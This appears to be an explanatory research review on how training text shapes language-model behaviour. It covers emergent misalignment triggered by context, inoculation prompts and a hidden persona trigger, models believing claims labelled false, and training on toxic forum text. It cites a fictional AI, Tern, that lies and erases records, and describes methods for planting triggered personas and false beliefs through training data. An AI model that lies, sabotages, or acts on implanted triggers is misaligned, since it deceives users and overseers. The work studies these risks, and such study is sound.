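The first row weakens the reassuring result about teaching. When a prompt said that the answer was for a class and would not contain deliberate errors, a model trained on insecure code for teaching might still reply to a question about men and women that women belong in the kitchen. But GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in the same test, so the problem is not equally serious in every model.

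In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The context had confined the misconduct to anything connected with the sea, rather than to recipes alone.

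Inoculation prompts can bring the misconduct back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that used the same unusual formatting as the biographical answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also gave that name when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close copies of it brought the persona back.

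What a model learns in a role can also spread to other roles. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to play an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. In all 30 combinations of model and new setting, the models still chose the belief they had learned more often than chance. Models trained to believe they were worthless were also about 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to believe they were worthy.

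These results suggest that c can be close to zero in ordinary conversation and much higher when something in a prompt resembles the training text. Developers may not know which details have this effect. By contrast, a person who has read a murder mystery doesn't usually start poisoning people when she is in a similar setting.

Dubiński and colleagues trained finished assistants on their own misconduct rather than on stories about someone else's, so we can't take the value of c for a thriller from their table. But the pattern suggests that a developer who wants to know whether Tern's lie has carried over should test the model in a scenario set in a remote station with a failing pump, as well as in ordinary chat.

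### Labels that say a text is false

The closest test of "it is only a story" is to train a model on text that says it is untrue. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false end up treating the claim as true. One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres.

According to the Ars Technica report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the belief persisted even when the documents repeated the warning many times or were presented as fiction. When someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, the models still predicted an easy win for Sheeran. Adding the correction that Noah Lyles won the gold reduced belief more, but the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

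Human readers rarely conclude that a novel's events really happened, and they avoid this mistake much better than models do. But labelling a story "fiction" did little to stop the students in Green and Brock's study from adopting its general beliefs about malls.

The result is hard to reconcile with how models treat the novels in their pretraining text. Models can discuss Harry Potter without claiming that Hogwarts is real. In a forum discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a commenter asked what would happen if Sheeran won his medal in a widely read novel and nobody ever wrote that he hadn't won it in real life. Famous novels are accompanied by reviews and encyclopedia entries that treat their characters as invented, while the extra training documents in the experiment had no accompanying text of this kind.

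The kind of label may also matter. A LessWrong user called gabeorosan ran small experiments and found that models mostly ignored statements that a document was false. Attributing the document to a well-known fiction author reduced belief significantly, and so did having a credible expert deny the claim. If this holds up, it fits the experiment with Alice and Bob. A model has seen many texts by novelists and can learn how they relate to the rest of its training data, but a bare denial at the top of a detailed report is unusual.

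### Learning which sources to trust

People sometimes discount a claim because they remember that it came from a novel. A model might similarly learn less from unreliable kinds of text during training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with aliases for famous people. For example, one training document might say that "xyz" means Cleopatra, while others contain questions and answers about xyz.

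Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with one string always matched the answers elsewhere in the training text, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz described a queen. Definitions with the other string never matched. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two strings, but without questions that could show which were right.

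The model used the new definitions more when they began with the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, so it could predict two texts equally well and still rely on one more than the other. Defenders of the villain-reading argument need an effect like this. However, on one test the model used definitions with a new string even more than those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

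Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found little sign of such discrimination in more natural text. They trained a much larger model on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. Crediting the claim to respected institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference to how strongly training instilled it. Whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

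The experiments may not contradict each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each source either always right or always wrong, and answers elsewhere showed which. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in documents that all agreed, so nothing in the new training text showed that a source was unreliable. A model may learn to discount a source that other text repeatedly contradicts, but not one that merely looks disreputable. It might not discount realistic thrillers in this way, since much of their detail about computers and police work is true.

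The models trained by Slocum and colleagues also showed little ability to trace their beliefs to their source. Telling a model that it had just learned something false, and asking it to reason from common sense, only slightly reduced its belief in the false claim. Some models could name the claim when asked what false information they had recently learned, but they named it about as often when asked for true information. Training had apparently made the claim more likely to come up without marking it as false.

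The models' prior knowledge did protect them from absurd claims. They abandoned the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law much more readily than the claim about cakes. This is little help with Tern, because a computer that erases a record is plausible.

### Toxic text and moral judgement

A reader must recognise what is wrong with a villain before disapproving of him, and bad examples may help a model recognise bad behaviour. Li and colleagues trained small models on clean web text with different amounts of added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. As the share of forum text rose, the models became better at detecting toxic language. The table compares a model trained without forum text with one whose training data was 10% forum text. The scores measure how toxic the models' writing was, from 0 to 100.

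| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns linked to toxicity while it writes. Training on the forum text made the model more toxic when nothing was done to correct it, but also made the toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the benefit of steering shrank when forum text made up more than 10% of the training data.

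This is good news for developers who can't remove every villain from their training text. It also adds plausibility to the similar explanation for why bad examples about AIs sometimes preceded better conduct. But the model had learned only to distinguish abuse from other text, not to disapprove of it. People then decided that abuse was bad and suppressed it. Someone who wanted more abuse could steer the same model the other way.

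Deceit may also be harder to isolate than abuse. An insult is usually recognisable from its words, but when a character says a pump worked "perfectly", the reader has to know whether it did to tell if the answer is honest. The study did not test lying, and its models had only about a billion parameters.

A reader's disapproval influences how a story affects her as she reads it. The training loss has no term for disapproval, so a finished assistant that condemns sabotage when asked may still become more likely to commit it after training on stories about saboteurs. In principle, a model could learn to be less affected by text it recognises as wicked, just as the model in the alias experiment learned to rely less on one string, but that experiment concerned useful information rather than morals.

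### What a model has in place of each safeguard

Context protects a model less well than knowing that a story is made up protects a reader. That knowledge works best at keeping readers from believing that particular events happened, and it is unclear how well it protects their aims. Context can confine a model's behaviour quite tightly, as it did with the poisonous recipes, but the boundary may follow an incidental detail such as the sea. Labels also did surprisingly little to stop models from treating particular events as real when they were trained on the documents in a concentrated batch after pretraining.

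A model again has a weaker substitute for a reader's ability to remember sources. It can learn to rely less on a source with a clearly bad record, but nothing here shows that it can later trace one of its habits to a novel and correct for it. People aren't very good at that either, so the disadvantage may be modest.

Nothing has yet been shown to replace a reader's moral judgement while a model is learning from a story. Training on toxic text can help a model recognise what a developer wants to suppress, and post-training can then make the assistant object to it. Although a reader with settled values doesn't need correcting after each book, this approach could be enough for a model if the developer's corrections reach every situation that matters.
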